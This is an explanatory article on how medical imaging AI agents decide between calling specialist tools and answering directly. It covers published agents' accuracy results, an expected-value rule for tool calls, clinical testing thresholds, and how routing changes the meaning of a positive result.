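# How medical AI agents choose between calling an imaging tool and answering directly, and how that choice can fail

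## The agent, its tools and the choice it makes

A medical imaging agent is software that answers questions about X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, and can run other programs on an image before it answers. Its controller is a multimodal language model, meaning one that takes in images as well as text, such as GPT-4o. The controller reads the question and the image, decides what to do next and writes the answer. The agent's specialist tools are separate models or programs that each do one imaging job, such as scoring an X-ray for signs of pneumonia or tracing the outline of the heart. For every question, the controller either gives a direct answer, based only on its own processing of the question and image, or calls one or more tools first. Routing is the choice between answering directly and calling a tool, together with the choice of which tool to call.

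### What the tools return

MedRAX, an early chest X-ray agent from the paper of the same name (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025), has a good set of tools to learn from. *EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reused six of them and listed the inputs and outputs of each.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes back | Model in MedRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Image | A score from 0 to 1 for each of 18 findings, pneumothorax among them | TorchXRayVision |
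| Detector (here a "phrase grounding" model) | Image and a phrase, such as "pleural effusion" | Coordinates of a box around the finding | Maira-2 |
| Segmenter | Image and a list of organs | A mask, meaning a map of the pixels that belong to each organ | PSPNet |
| Report generator | Image | Written findings and a short overall impression | A model trained on the CheXpert Plus reports |
| Question-answering model | Image and a question | Free text | CheXagent, LLaVA-Med |

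A classifier score applies to the whole film and doesn't show where a finding is, while a box shows roughly where it is. Software can compute a width or an area from a mask, although according to the description of MedRAX's segmenter, the area is unreliable unless the image came in as DICOM, the file format hospitals use for scans.

CT allows more measurements because the scan is three-dimensional and its densities have units. *CT-Navigator* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives its controller a tool that returns an organ's volume, length, width and density, and a separate detector that finds lung nodules and estimates their size.

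### One question, answered two ways

Suppose a doctor uploads a frontal chest X-ray and asks whether it shows a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, so that the lung partly collapses. A small one may show only as a hair-thin line near the top of the lung, and people miss it too.

When the controller answers directly, it generates a sentence such as "No pneumothorax is visible" from the image and the question alone. It may write out some reasoning first, but no other model has examined the image.

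With a tool, the controller starts with a line of reasoning, perhaps that the upper left edge looks unclear and a dedicated model should score it. Then it writes this:

```
{"tool": "chest_xray_classifier", "image_path": "film_01.png"}
```

That is the whole call. It is a scrap of text in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, with the name of a tool and the inputs (or "arguments") that the tool needs. The controller cannot run anything itself. An ordinary program picks the call out of the controller's output, runs the classifier and adds the result to the text that the controller reads next:

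```
{"Pneumothorax": 0.71, "Effusion": 0.12, "Atelectasis": 0.09}
```

The controller can again either answer or call another tool. Suppose it calls the phrase-grounding model with the word "pneumothorax", gets back the coordinates of a box along the upper left chest wall, and then gives its final answer, a probable small pneumothorax on the left. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of the reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer.

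This pattern is called ReAct, from "reasoning and acting", and MedRAX follows it closely. On each pass through the loop, MedRAX's controller can ask the user for more information, give its response, or pick a tool. If it picks a tool, the result goes into a short-term memory and the loop starts over, up to a time limit. In Fu and colleagues' version, the model's action at every step is either a tool call or a final answer. So these agents choose whether to use a tool at each step, with no separate setting for it at the start. They answer directly when they end the loop on the first pass, and they face the same choice again after each tool call.

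Real loops can run much longer than the invented one. When Li and colleagues ran MedRAX's tools under a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-VL 32B, the controller averaged about 3.4 calls to the grounding model, 2.5 to the classifier and 2.1 to the report generator per multiple-choice question. Some questions come with several images, which may partly explain the number of calls. A question took about 64 seconds.

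Some programs in an agent run without the controller choosing to call them. In *X-Ragent* (2026), another chest X-ray system, the controller decides when to crop the image, mark out a region or look up evidence, but measurements run automatically in the background after a check that the image is suitable for measuring.

### Whether to call, which tool, and how far to believe it

Tool use involves at least three decisions, and an agent can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

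The agent's most visible choice is whether to call a tool at all. In the invented case, the direct answer was wrong and a call would have corrected it. On another film, the direct answer might have been right, and a call would only take time and risk a bad result.

Separately, the controller must choose which tool to call and what arguments to pass. MedRAX's segmenter offers a fixed list of anatomical structures (lungs, heart, aorta, collarbones and so on) that doesn't include pneumothorax, so a controller that sends it the doctor's question gets an outline of the left lung but no answer. LLaVA-Med would accept the question, but according to its description, it may be less reliable for detailed chest X-ray work. The controller can also choose a suitable tool but pass it the wrong arguments. Li and colleagues describe a question that depended on comparing a frontal and a side view, where the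 controller sent CheXagent the same film twice and got weak evidence back.

The controller must also decide how far to trust a tool's result. The classifier's description explains that higher scores mean higher likelihood but gives no cutoff, so the controller has to judge whether 0.71 counts as a yes. Fallahpour and colleagues report a case in which the question was what sort of tube an X-ray showed. LLaVA-Med pointed to the wrong answer, other tools pointed to a chest tube, and the controller correctly chose the chest tube. That decision shows only in the final answer and perhaps in the written reasoning, not in the list of calls, which makes it the hardest of the three to check from the outside.

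Li and colleagues argue that the last two decisions are harder in medicine than in most other uses of tools, because an imaging model may work well on one patient's film and poorly on the next, unlike a calculator, which works equally well on every sum. A fixed description of the tool cannot convey that variation.

### Specialist tools and specialist roles

In this field, "specialist" can also mean a language model given a medical job title, which is easily confused with a specialist tool. In *MedRoute* (Vayani, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), a "General Practitioner" router sends a case to, for instance, a cardiologist, then a thoracic surgeon, then a haematologist, and a moderator combines their opinions. These agents all run on the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini. The router does not receive the image and works from a caption that another model writes.

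Asking one model several times in different roles may well improve its reasoning, but seems unlikely to add much to what it perceives. The results are consistent with this. The full MedRoute system scored 2.9 and 4.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1-mini alone on two sets of text-only questions, and between 0.1 and 0.7 points higher on three sets with images. Five datasets are thin evidence for a general rule, but readers have good reason to check whether the "specialist agents" in a claim are different models or the same one.

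A tool can itself be a language model. CheXagent and LLaVA-Med both write free text, but they count as specialist tools in MedRAX because each has its own training on medical images, and so can be right about an X-ray when the controller is wrong, or the reverse.

### Why combine the two kinds of model

A classifier with 18 outputs cannot report any other finding, compare today's film with last week's, or take account of the patient's history. Specialist models that accept questions still struggle when the questions vary. Fallahpour and colleagues tested several models on ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 six-option questions they built from 675 published chest cases. CheXagent got 39.5% right and LLaVA-Med 28.7%, where random guessing would get about 17%. GPT-4o, with no special medical training, got 56.4%, which suggests that breadth and the ability to discuss a case both matter a lot.

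General models are weaker at fine visual work. In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) consider them unreliable for tasks that need stable measurements and precision down to the voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel), such as identifying the exact edge of a lesion, a very small structure or a subtle sign on CT. These details often show what stage a disease has reached or whether a tumour has grown since the last scan. Their system therefore passes such work to imaging models, which they call the language model's "external senses".

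In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether this weakness comes from a lack of medical knowledge or from poor use of the image. With three clinicians, they assembled about 28,000 questions, each tied to a marked region of a medical image. The questions were only about where something is or what it looks like, so that medical knowledge would matter little. They then measured how much of a model's attention, the internal weighting that links words to patches of the image, fell inside the marked region. All eight medical models they tested matched the right region less well on medical images than on everyday photographs. A general-purpose model, LLaVA-v1.5, had the same trouble with medical images. Attention is an indirect sign of what a model relies on, and these were open models much smaller than today's best controllers, so the finding may not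 fully apply to those controllers. Still, it suggests that training on more medical text alone would not fix the problem.

Adding tools improved ClinFusion's performance. For the smaller of its two versions, the score for written chest X-ray reports rose by 12.4 points, while scores on multiple-choice CT questions rose by between 2.2 and 5.5. Describing an image in full requires closer examination than choosing an answer from a list. Six radiologists who compared anonymised reports on 300 cases also ranked the model with tools first, ahead of the same model without them. However, the tools included a search of the medical literature, so the imaging models may not account for all of the improvement.

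### MedRAX and what came after

MedRAX appeared in February 2025. Its standard version uses GPT-4o as the controller, with no extra training. The developers give the model a written description of each tool and let it choose. To add a tool, developers write a short piece of code that specifies the tool's inputs, outputs and abilities. Besides the tools in the table, the full set includes a second segmenter (MedSAM), a generator of synthetic X-rays, and utilities for reading and displaying files.

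On ChestAgentBench, MedRAX scored 63.1%, against 56.4% for GPT-4o alone. In one case, GPT-4o alone gave the wrong answer, pneumonia that was worse on the right. MedRAX called the report generator and then the segmenter, and gave the correct answer, a pneumothorax on the left.

MedRAX did less well on a second benchmark, CheXbench. On one group of questions, its controller, GPT-4o, scored 85.4% without the tools, while MedRAX scored 82.9%. On another group, where random guessing would score 50%, CheXagent alone scored 59.0% and MedRAX only 52.6%, even though MedRAX has a version of CheXagent among its tools. An agent can therefore be less accurate than one of the models it uses. Fallahpour and colleagues list contradictory tool outputs as a weakness of MedRAX, along with slow responses and the lack of a sound way to express uncertainty.

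Much of the later work trains the controller to choose. *Meissa* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), for example, teaches a small model when to answer directly. CT-Navigator, from November 2026, extends the approach to three-dimensional CT scans. Instead of training the controller, EATS shows it records of how each tool performed on similar past questions.

Two training methods recur in this work. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example trajectories, including the reasoning and tool calls, and train the model to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers need a way to recognise a good outcome, but they don't have to show the model the right sequence of calls. CT-Navigator uses both methods, first supervised fine-tuning on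 8,904 example trajectories and then reinforcement learning on 33,219 questions.

Controllers have meanwhile become much better at answering without tools. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 alone answers 82.4% of ChestAgentBench's 2,500 questions correctly. Adding MedRAX's tools raises that to 83.1%, a gain of about 18 questions that could be due to chance. Adding them to GPT-4o had gained almost 170. GPT-5.5 reaches 85.7% with the same six tools when it also has the records of past tool use.

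## Working out when a tool call is worth making

MedRAX's tools gave GPT-5.5 a net gain of about 18 correct answers out of 2,500 questions. They may have corrected 18 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 200 and spoiled 182. In the second case, the agent would have far more to gain from choosing better when to call them. To find out which happened, a tester has to run every question both with and without the tools and compare the answers case by case.

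### Good calls and bad calls

The comparison can come out four ways, and the name for each depends on whether the controller made the call.

| Answer without the call | Answer with the call | If the controller called | If it answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Helpful call | Missed call |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful call | Right answer, harm avoided |
| Right | Right | Unnecessary call | Right answer, time saved |
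| Wrong | Wrong | Futile call | Wrong answer that the tool could not have fixed |

These names describe a call's effect on the answer, not how sensible the call looked beforehand. They are also largely independent of whether the agent followed a reference trajectory, the expert-approved sequence of calls that a benchmark such as *MedCTA* (2026) supplies for each case. An agent can follow that sequence exactly and still give a wrong answer.

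In ordinary use, an agent answers either with a tool call or without it, so nobody can be certain whether a given call helped. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) approximated the comparison by interrupting an agent just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls and making it choose an answer each time. They used everyday images, not medical ones. The agent's answer went from wrong to right in 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%. The other 78.3% did not immediately change whether the answer was right. This method undercounts delayed benefits, because a call that helps only by making a later call useful is counted as making no difference.

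The alternative is to run each whole question under two prompts, one that forbids tools and one that permits them. *Beacon* (2026) does this for general visual reasoning, then counts the gains from tools on questions the model fails without them and the harms on questions it solves without them.

Random variation between runs can look like an effect of the tool. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, with or without the tool. If a tester compares one run with the tool and one without, the call will look helpful 21% of the time and harmful another 21%. Repeating both runs many times shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

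### What a bad call can do to a patient

In the invented pneumothorax case, answering "no" directly would have been a missed tool call. The patient might go home with a partly collapsed lung that later gets worse. Missed calls are also the hardest errors to notice afterwards, because the trajectory contains only a short answer.

A harmful call can return a false "yes", which can lead to an unnecessary scan, biopsy or chest drain, or a false "no", which can make the agent drop a correct diagnosis. Chen and colleagues describe a 70-year-old woman whose X-ray showed a large mass in the left side of the chest. Meissa, their small trained controller, used the phrase-grounding tool to look for "tension pneumothorax", an emergency in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. The tool returned a box, and Meissa gave tension pneumothorax as the diagnosis, although CheXagent had found none.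 The woman had a teratoma, a kind of tumour, and needed surgery. Doctors treat a tension pneumothorax at once by putting a needle or tube into the chest, so acting on Meissa's answer could have injured her and delayed the right operation. Chen and colleagues don't report what Meissa would have answered without tools, so these calls may have been harmful or only futile.

Human readers seem open to the same kind of influence. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), readers examined breast-screening films, some of which a computer had marked. They were more likely to recall women whose films had marks, both among the cancers and among 861 normal cases. A recalled woman with no cancer faces more tests and a worrying wait. The marks may not have caused all of those recalls, because a computer often marks things that also look odd to a person.

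An unnecessary call mostly wastes time. Meissa took about 1.2 seconds per question when it always answered directly and 10.6 seconds when it always used tools. The delay would hardly matter to one patient but might matter to a department with a queue of emergency films.

Futile calls also take time, and sometimes much more of it. In one question, Chen and colleagues asked why an 18-year-old with bronchiolitis obliterans, a scarring of the small airways, had normal-looking X-rays. Meissa kept calling tools to look for an abnormality until the software stopped it after 25 steps, without an answer. A clinician can at least see that kind of failure. It is probably worse when the tool results fail to correct a wrong answer and appear to confirm it.

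### The rule

Before a call, the controller cannot know which row of the table it is in. It can only work with chances. Let *p* be the chance that the call would rescue a wrong answer, and *q* the chance that it would spoil a right one. Let *V* be the value of a rescue, *C* the cost of a spoiled answer, and *D* the cost of the delay, including computing time. A rescue gains *V* and a spoiled answer loses *C*. In the other two rows the answer is as right or wrong as before, so the call gains nothing there. The delay costs *D* in all four. On average, then, a call gains *pV* − *qC* − *D*, and it is worth making when

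*p* × *V* > *q* × *C* + *D*

If rescuing a wrong answer does as much good as spoiling a right one does harm, and the call itself carries no penalty, this condition simplifies to *p* > *q*. Liu, Song and colleagues derive the same rule differently. They define a call's value as the chance of a right final answer if the call runs, minus the chance if the software skips it. Questions answered correctly either way add equally to both chances and cancel, which leaves *p* − *q*, and this is positive when *p* > *q*.

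Whether to call a tool depends on how good the tool is as well as how unsure the controller is. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's need for help, meaning how badly it does alone, from the tool's utility, meaning how much the tool improves or worsens the answer. Need limits *p*, because a tool cannot correct an answer that was already right. But need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on the tool, so an unsure controller with a bad tool should often keep its own answer.

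Their own test, which used web search and a calculator, shows a case where frequent calls do help. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, described people, places and other entities with or without a search engine. Where its unaided answer was poor or middling, searching improved it 44% of the time. Where the answer was already good, searching made it worse 32% of the time. If every improvement and every decline counts equally, searching helps on average once the chance of a poor or middling unaided answer passes about 42%. That chance was 70%, and searching every time raised the model's average score from 0.61 to 0.76. When the model chose for itself, it searched on only 30% of questions and scored 0.72, so it must have missed some useful searches. Perfect choices made with hindsight would have scored 0.81.

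In medical imaging, *p* varies a lot with the kind of question. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) compares five controllers on difficult surgical scenes, using the same prompts with tools off and on. With tools on, all five were better at spotting instruments (by 1.4 to 9.7 points) and at recognising the surgeon's actions (by 4.6 to 26.2 points). On judgements such as the surgeon's level of skill, some controllers improved and others got worse.

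Even a perfect tool leaves many wrong answers uncorrected. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tumours on CT, includes a test in which the tools always return the correct result. Errors on measurement questions fell from 70% to 36%, but errors on recognition questions barely changed. On 17 to 18% of questions, the agent looped until it hit its step limit. So *p* depends on how well the controller uses the tool as well as on the tool's accuracy.

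The harder thing to explain is why *q* isn't zero. A controller that could simply disregard a bad result would lose nothing from a free call. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, start from the fact that an imaging tool computes its output from the image, so the output cannot contain anything about the patient that the image lacks. It can still help, because a controller with limited powers may find a measured width easier to use than the pixels behind it. They measure this help as

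log(probability of the correct answer, given the image and the result) − log(probability of the correct answer, given the image alone)

The average of this quantity cannot fall below zero for a reader who can ignore the tool's result. Language models cannot do this, according to Zhang and colleagues, because whatever enters a model's context affects its answer. The average can then be negative, meaning the tool has made the correct answer harder to reach. They call it "evidence hijacking" when right answers turn wrong.

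### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Doctors consider some wrong answers worse than others, but the rule so far treats them all alike. Suppose the question is whether a film shows a certain disease, and the controller can call a detector that is right for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the controller always adopts the detector's result.

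Suppose the controller is about to answer "no", and the true chance of disease is 5%. The tool detects 90% of disease and raises a false alarm in 10% of healthy patients. Calling it therefore has a 4.5% chance (0.05 × 0.9) of catching a disease the controller would have missed, and a 9.5% chance (0.95 × 0.1) of raising a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the controller should not call the tool. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the comparison becomes 45 (4.5 × 10) against 9.5, and the controller should call it.

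Now suppose the controller is about to answer "yes" and the chance of disease is 95%. Its confidence is the same as before, and the chances of a rescue and of a spoiled answer are still 4.5% and 9.5%. But a rescue now only removes a false alarm, while a spoiled answer is a missed disease. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the call's expected benefit is 4.5 and its expected harm is 95, so it isn't worth making. Fear of missed disease is therefore a reason to check negative answers, but not to let an imperfect tool overturn positive ones. A router that uses only the controller's confidence will treat both cases the same.

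Doctors have used this sort of reasoning since the 1970s, when Pauker and Kassirer proposed a threshold for deciding whether to treat. They later added two more for deciding whether to test. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas. Below a lower threshold, even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to treat. Above an upper one, even a negative result would leave it too likely to ignore. Testing makes sense only in between. For the invented detector, with free calls, the thresholds are these:

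| | A miss costs the same as a false alarm | A miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Call if the chance of disease is above | 10% | 1.1% |
| and below | 90% | 47% |

The whole range moves down as misses become more harmful. If the call itself causes harm or uses scarce resources, the range also narrows, because calls near its edges are no longer worthwhile. de Rooij and colleagues make the same point about invasive tests and clinics with few resources.

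Clinicians' thresholds for testing can also vary widely with the patient's condition. In one study, clinicians responded to invented cases of possible tuberculosis in patients with HIV. For a stable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis in the lungs or elsewhere outside the brain, their decisions implied that a rapid genetic test was worth doing when the chance of disease was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%. The test was the same, but the range was lower for the unstable patient because leaving the disease untreated was more dangerous.

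Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and people disagree. Formulas based on the harms of tuberculosis and of its treatment give a treatment threshold of roughly a 2 to 3% chance of disease, but most physicians, when asked directly, give one between 20 and 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians may feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. A developer who trains a controller on plain accuracy has also made this decision, because accuracy counts a missed pneumothorax the same as a falsely reported one.

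Whether a call is worth making also depends on what happens after the answer. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives the general principle that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence the patient's care. By that standard, a call that would only refine the wording of a report may not be worth making, even if it takes just ten seconds.

### Meissa with tools always on, always off and by choice

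Chen and colleagues' experiments with Meissa are among the few that let us apply the rule to a medical agent. They ran Meissa on ChestAgentBench under two fixed policies and under its own routing, then compared all three with a hypothetical "oracle router" that always picks the option that works.

| Policy | Right answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 54.2% | 1.2 |
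| Always use tools | 45.9% | 10.6 |
| Meissa's own routing | 62.8% | 4.1 |
| Oracle router | 63.2% | 3.4 |

The paper doesn't include a case-by-case comparison, but readers can work one out from the accuracies by subtraction if the oracle counts a question as right whenever either fixed policy got it right. The paper's description supports that reading, because the oracle chooses the best strategy for each question according to which one was correct in testing.

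- Tools rescue a wrong answer in 63.2 − 54.2 = 9.0% of cases.
- Tools spoil a right answer in 63.2 − 45.9 = 17.3%.
- Both policies are right in 54.2 − 17.3 = 36.9%.
- Both are wrong in 100 − 63.2 = 36.8%.

Forced tool calls spoiled almost two right answers for each wrong one they corrected. They corrected about 20% of Meissa's wrong direct answers and spoiled about 32% of its right ones. If those rates held for every question and all mistakes were equally serious, a call would be worth making only when the direct answer had at least a 62% chance of being wrong.

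The danger may well be smaller than the 17.3% suggests. Meissa learned from examples in which easy questions got direct answers, so forcing it to use tools on those questions puts it in an unfamiliar position. In another test, Chen and colleagues let Meissa choose whether to use tools but capped the number of tool rounds. Its accuracy on hard questions rose from 38.5% with no tools to 60.4% with no cap, while its accuracy on easy ones fell from 61.2% to 59.6%, a much smaller harm than when tool use was forced.

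Meissa's own routing looks almost too good. To score 62.8%, a router choosing between the two fixed policies' answers would have to gain at least 8.6 of the 9.0 points available from rescues and lose no more than 0.4 of the 17.3 points at risk from harm. Few routers could be expected to do that. The gap between Meissa's score and the oracle's is also smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 1.2 points.

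Other numbers in the paper are also hard to reconcile. Meissa sent 28% of questions to tools, and on the ChestAgentBench questions it sent there, accuracy was 66.5% with tools and 54.2% with them disabled. A gain of 12.3 points on 28% of questions adds about 3.4 points overall, but routing beat direct answers by 8.6 points. Perhaps Meissa works better when it can choose than under either fixed policy, in which case the oracle isn't a true upper limit. The comparison is good evidence that choosing beats always calling tools, but weaker evidence that a small model can route almost perfectly.

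Two studies of general images suggest that Meissa's pattern isn't unusual. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that write short programs to crop images or do calculations. They then retested each agent, with tools forbidden, on the questions where it had used a tool.

| Agent | What the percentages count | Rescued | Spoiled | Right either way | Wrong either way |
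|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meissa, tools forced | All questions | 9.0% | 17.3% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepEyesV2 | Questions with a tool call | 9.3% | 9.4% | 52.3% | 29.0% |
| Thyme | Questions with a tool call | 4.5% | 4.0% | 71.3% | 20.3% |
| ToolGate's baseline agent | Single calls | 11.8% | 9.9% | 78.3% for both together | |

The rows count different things, so small differences between them mean little. In every row, though, most calls changed nothing, and calls rescued about as many answers as they spoiled, or fewer. Guo and colleagues describe a call that could hardly have helped. An agent was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of, and it wrote a program that only reopened the photograph, without cropping or enlarging it. A model with no tools answered correctly on its first attempt.

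### Routing changes what a positive result means

Routing also decides which patients' images reach a tool, and that changes how much its results should be trusted. In an invented example, the same detector as before has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90 of every 100 patients who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90 of every 100 who don't). One controller sends it every film, and 2% of those show the disease. Another sends only films that look suspicious, and 30% of those show it. Each controller sends 1,000 films.

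| Share of images with disease | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Chance that a positive is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 2 | 16% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 30 | 79% |

A positive result is probably a false alarm with the first controller and probably right with the second. A negative result is less reassuring with the second, because about 1 in 22 of the patients the detector clears has the disease, compared with 1 in 442 with the first. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) makes the same kind of comparison for two tests for latent tuberculosis. A developer who changes an agent's routing may therefore also have to change how the controller interprets the tool's output, even if the tool stays the same.

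The first row also shows how accuracy can be misleading. A controller that answered "no" to all 1,000 films would be right 98% of the time but miss all 20 sick patients. One that always followed the detector would be right only 90% of the time but find 18 of them. Under the cost rule, and ignoring delay, following the detector is better if a miss is more than 98 ÷ 18, or about 5.4, times as bad as a false alarm.

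All of this assumes that the detector is equally accurate on both sets of films, which it may not be. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that sensitivity and specificity change with the mix of patients. People close to the borderline are the easiest to misclassify, and a selected group may contain more of them. In one of their invented examples, developers try a test for bacterial infection first on clear-cut hospital cases and healthy controls, then on the general population. A positive result in a family doctor's surgery means a 78% chance of infection if calculated with the first set of accuracy figures, but 50% with the second.

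They generally expect a test to show higher sensitivity and lower specificity in a higher-risk group. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a link between accuracy and prevalence, with specificity falling by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each extra point of prevalence. If the invented detector followed the steepest of those trends, its specificity would drop from 90% on the first controller's films to 76% on the second's. The second controller's films would then produce 168 false alarms instead of 70, and the chance that a positive is right would be about 62% instead of 79%.

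A detector may be less accurate on the films a controller routes to it than on films overall. Films that the controller finds difficult may also be difficult for the detector, perhaps because the image is blurred or the abnormality is faint. Developers therefore need to measure the detector's accuracy on the films their controller sends, rather than rely on its overall accuracy.

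## Routing without retraining the model: fixed rules, prompts and a separate gate

A developer can change how an agent routes without retraining the language model that acts as its controller. Fixed rules can determine which tools run, written instructions can guide the controller's choice, or a small separate model can approve or block each call the controller proposes. All three work with a commercial model that a hospital cannot retrain.

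### Fixed rules

Sending every image to a tool removes any doubt about which ones reach it. *Agent One Technical Report* (Farez, 2026) describes a radiology platform that does this for screening mammograms, chest X-rays and brain MRI. Image models always run first to find, outline or measure abnormalities, and a second stage then drafts a report for the radiologist. For X-rays and brain MRI, deterministic rules (the same input always gives the same output) build the report from fixed templates.

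In the mammography module, a vision-language model describes the study, but rules decide whether its description goes into the report. If the study comes out as negative or benign, the system drafts a report. Every other study gets a standard text that leaves the interpretation to the radiologist. A physician must review, edit and sign every draft.

In a system like this, the classifier would run on the invented pneumothorax film whatever the doctor had asked and however normal the film looked, so the agent could not skip that call. A tester could also list and check every route from image to report, which is not feasible when a controller chooses its own sequence of calls. Because the classifier would run on the same mix of patients that the clinic sees, the chance that a positive result is right would change only when the clinic's patients or equipment did.

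The drawback is that nothing in the system can set aside a bad tool result, so the results of harmful calls go straight into the draft. A template also can't answer a question its designers didn't foresee, such as whether a shadow has grown since March. The mammography rule keeps the language model's description out of the report when a study looks suspicious, but if the system has classed a cancer as benign, the radiologist receives a reassuring draft. Safety then depends on how rarely the system makes that mistake and how carefully the radiologist reads.

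Inspecting an image selectively can be more accurate than inspecting everything. *MammoSeek* (2026) describes a mammography agent that surveys the whole image and then magnifies selected spots. Selective zooming was more accurate and took less computation than inspecting every candidate.

Fixed rules and a language model's judgement can also be combined. The agent in *Policy-Driven CT-Agent* (2026) decides whether a case needs another phase of a contrast CT, meaning images from a different moment as injected dye moves through the body. If the hospital's clinical criteria require the extra phase, the agent adds it; otherwise the language model decides. This kind of rule can only add steps, so it prevents missed calls in situations that someone can specify in advance but doesn't reduce unnecessary calls. For example, a chest X-ray agent might always run its pneumothorax classifier on films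 taken after a lung biopsy.

### Prompts and tool descriptions

MedRAX instructs its controller to rely on its own reading of the image and treat tools as complementary evidence. *MammoClaw* (2026), an agent for grading mammograms, has a stricter prompt, under which the controller may use a tool only when it "materially helps", may inspect a region of the image at most twice, and may look up category definitions once. A tester can check the limits by counting calls. The "materially helps" condition is harder to check, because the controller has to estimate whether a tool will help, and nobody can know that before the call.

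Routing by type of task is easier for the controller than judging how reliable its own reading of a particular image would be. In ClinFusion, for example, Yuan and colleagues reserve the specialist models for fine visual work, so the controller only has to recognise a request for such work.

Once the controller has decided to call a segmenter, it still has to specify a useful target. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TUNE, whose prompt calls for a target that would help separate the possible answers, not just one related to the question. For example, if the question is which lung disease a scan shows, an outline of the lung is relevant but nearly useless, while an outline of a ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch that some diseases cause and others don't, may settle the question.

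The controller also gets a description of what its segmenter can do. One segmenter, BiomedParse, accepts only words from a fixed vocabulary of organs and lesions. Another, MedSAM, can outline almost anything but needs a location, so a language model must first draw a box around the target.

This kind of tool use raised the accuracy of an unchanged small model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 0.8 to 5.5 points on four datasets. Huang and colleagues built those datasets so that every question concerned a region worth outlining. On three public datasets without that guarantee, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Good instructions for making a call are evidently not enough to make the controller skip calls when it should.

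Liu and colleagues tried two prompt instructions to guide tool use in their general-image agent, and both lowered its average accuracy. Without them, the agent made 2.73 calls per question and got 70.8% right. The first instruction told it to use tools sparingly, only when it could not answer from the image alone. Calls fell slightly, to 2.40, and accuracy fell to 69.8%, though the change varied from a gain of 2.8 points on one benchmark to a loss of 5.8 on another. The second instruction asked the agent to report whether each tool was worthwhile. Calls more than doubled, to 5.88, and accuracy dropped to 60.0%.

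Warnings about bad tool results were only partly effective. Liu and colleagues took photographs known to contain an object and, in place of a detector's result, gave the model a false message that the object was absent. The model's probability that it could see the object was 14%, compared with 99% when the message was true. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the probability from 14% to 46%.

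Prompts are still the natural place to start because they cost almost nothing, a clinician can read them, and a developer can undo a change in a minute. But these results give little reason to assume that a sensible instruction will work as intended, so each wording needs testing with the particular model and tools.

### Can a description convey how accurate a tool is?

Even if the hypothetical detector's description gave its true sensitivity and specificity, the controller couldn't judge how likely a result is to be correct without knowing how common the disease is among the films it sends. A developer could measure that rate and add it to the description. But the controller still couldn't tell from a fixed description whether the detector will work on a particular patient's blurred film.

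A tool's stated accuracy may be a poor guide to whether a model should call it. Huang and colleagues gave a fine-tuned version of their model perfect outlines, taken from the datasets' reference answers. On chest X-rays from a COVID dataset, the outlines corrected a wrong answer on 8.1% of questions and made a correct answer wrong on 5.7%.

How the software draws the outline also affects accuracy. Huang and colleagues kept the outlined region fixed and compared a coloured overlay with calipers, the measuring marks that radiologists put across a lesion. Calipers raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by 14.7 points on the COVID X-rays and lowered it by 6.0 points on images of bowel polyps. Only testing can show how much a result helps a particular controller on a given type of question and in a given format.

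Li and colleagues designed EATS to supply that experience. After each case, the controller scores every tool call it made, from −1 to 1, on five criteria:

- whether the result was clinically relevant
- whether it added information
- whether it helped tell diagnoses apart
- whether the reasoning made proper use of it
- whether it agreed with the final answer

The software stores the average in a memory, along with the tool's name and the arguments. When a new question arrives, the controller extracts descriptive tags from it, and a small text model turns the tags into a list of 384 numbers. The software compares that list with those of past questions and adds the records of up to three very close matches to the controller's context before the controller chooses a tool. If nothing matches, the agent works from the descriptions alone.

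| Controller on ChestAgentBench | No tools | Tools, no memory | Tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | not reported | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.1% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

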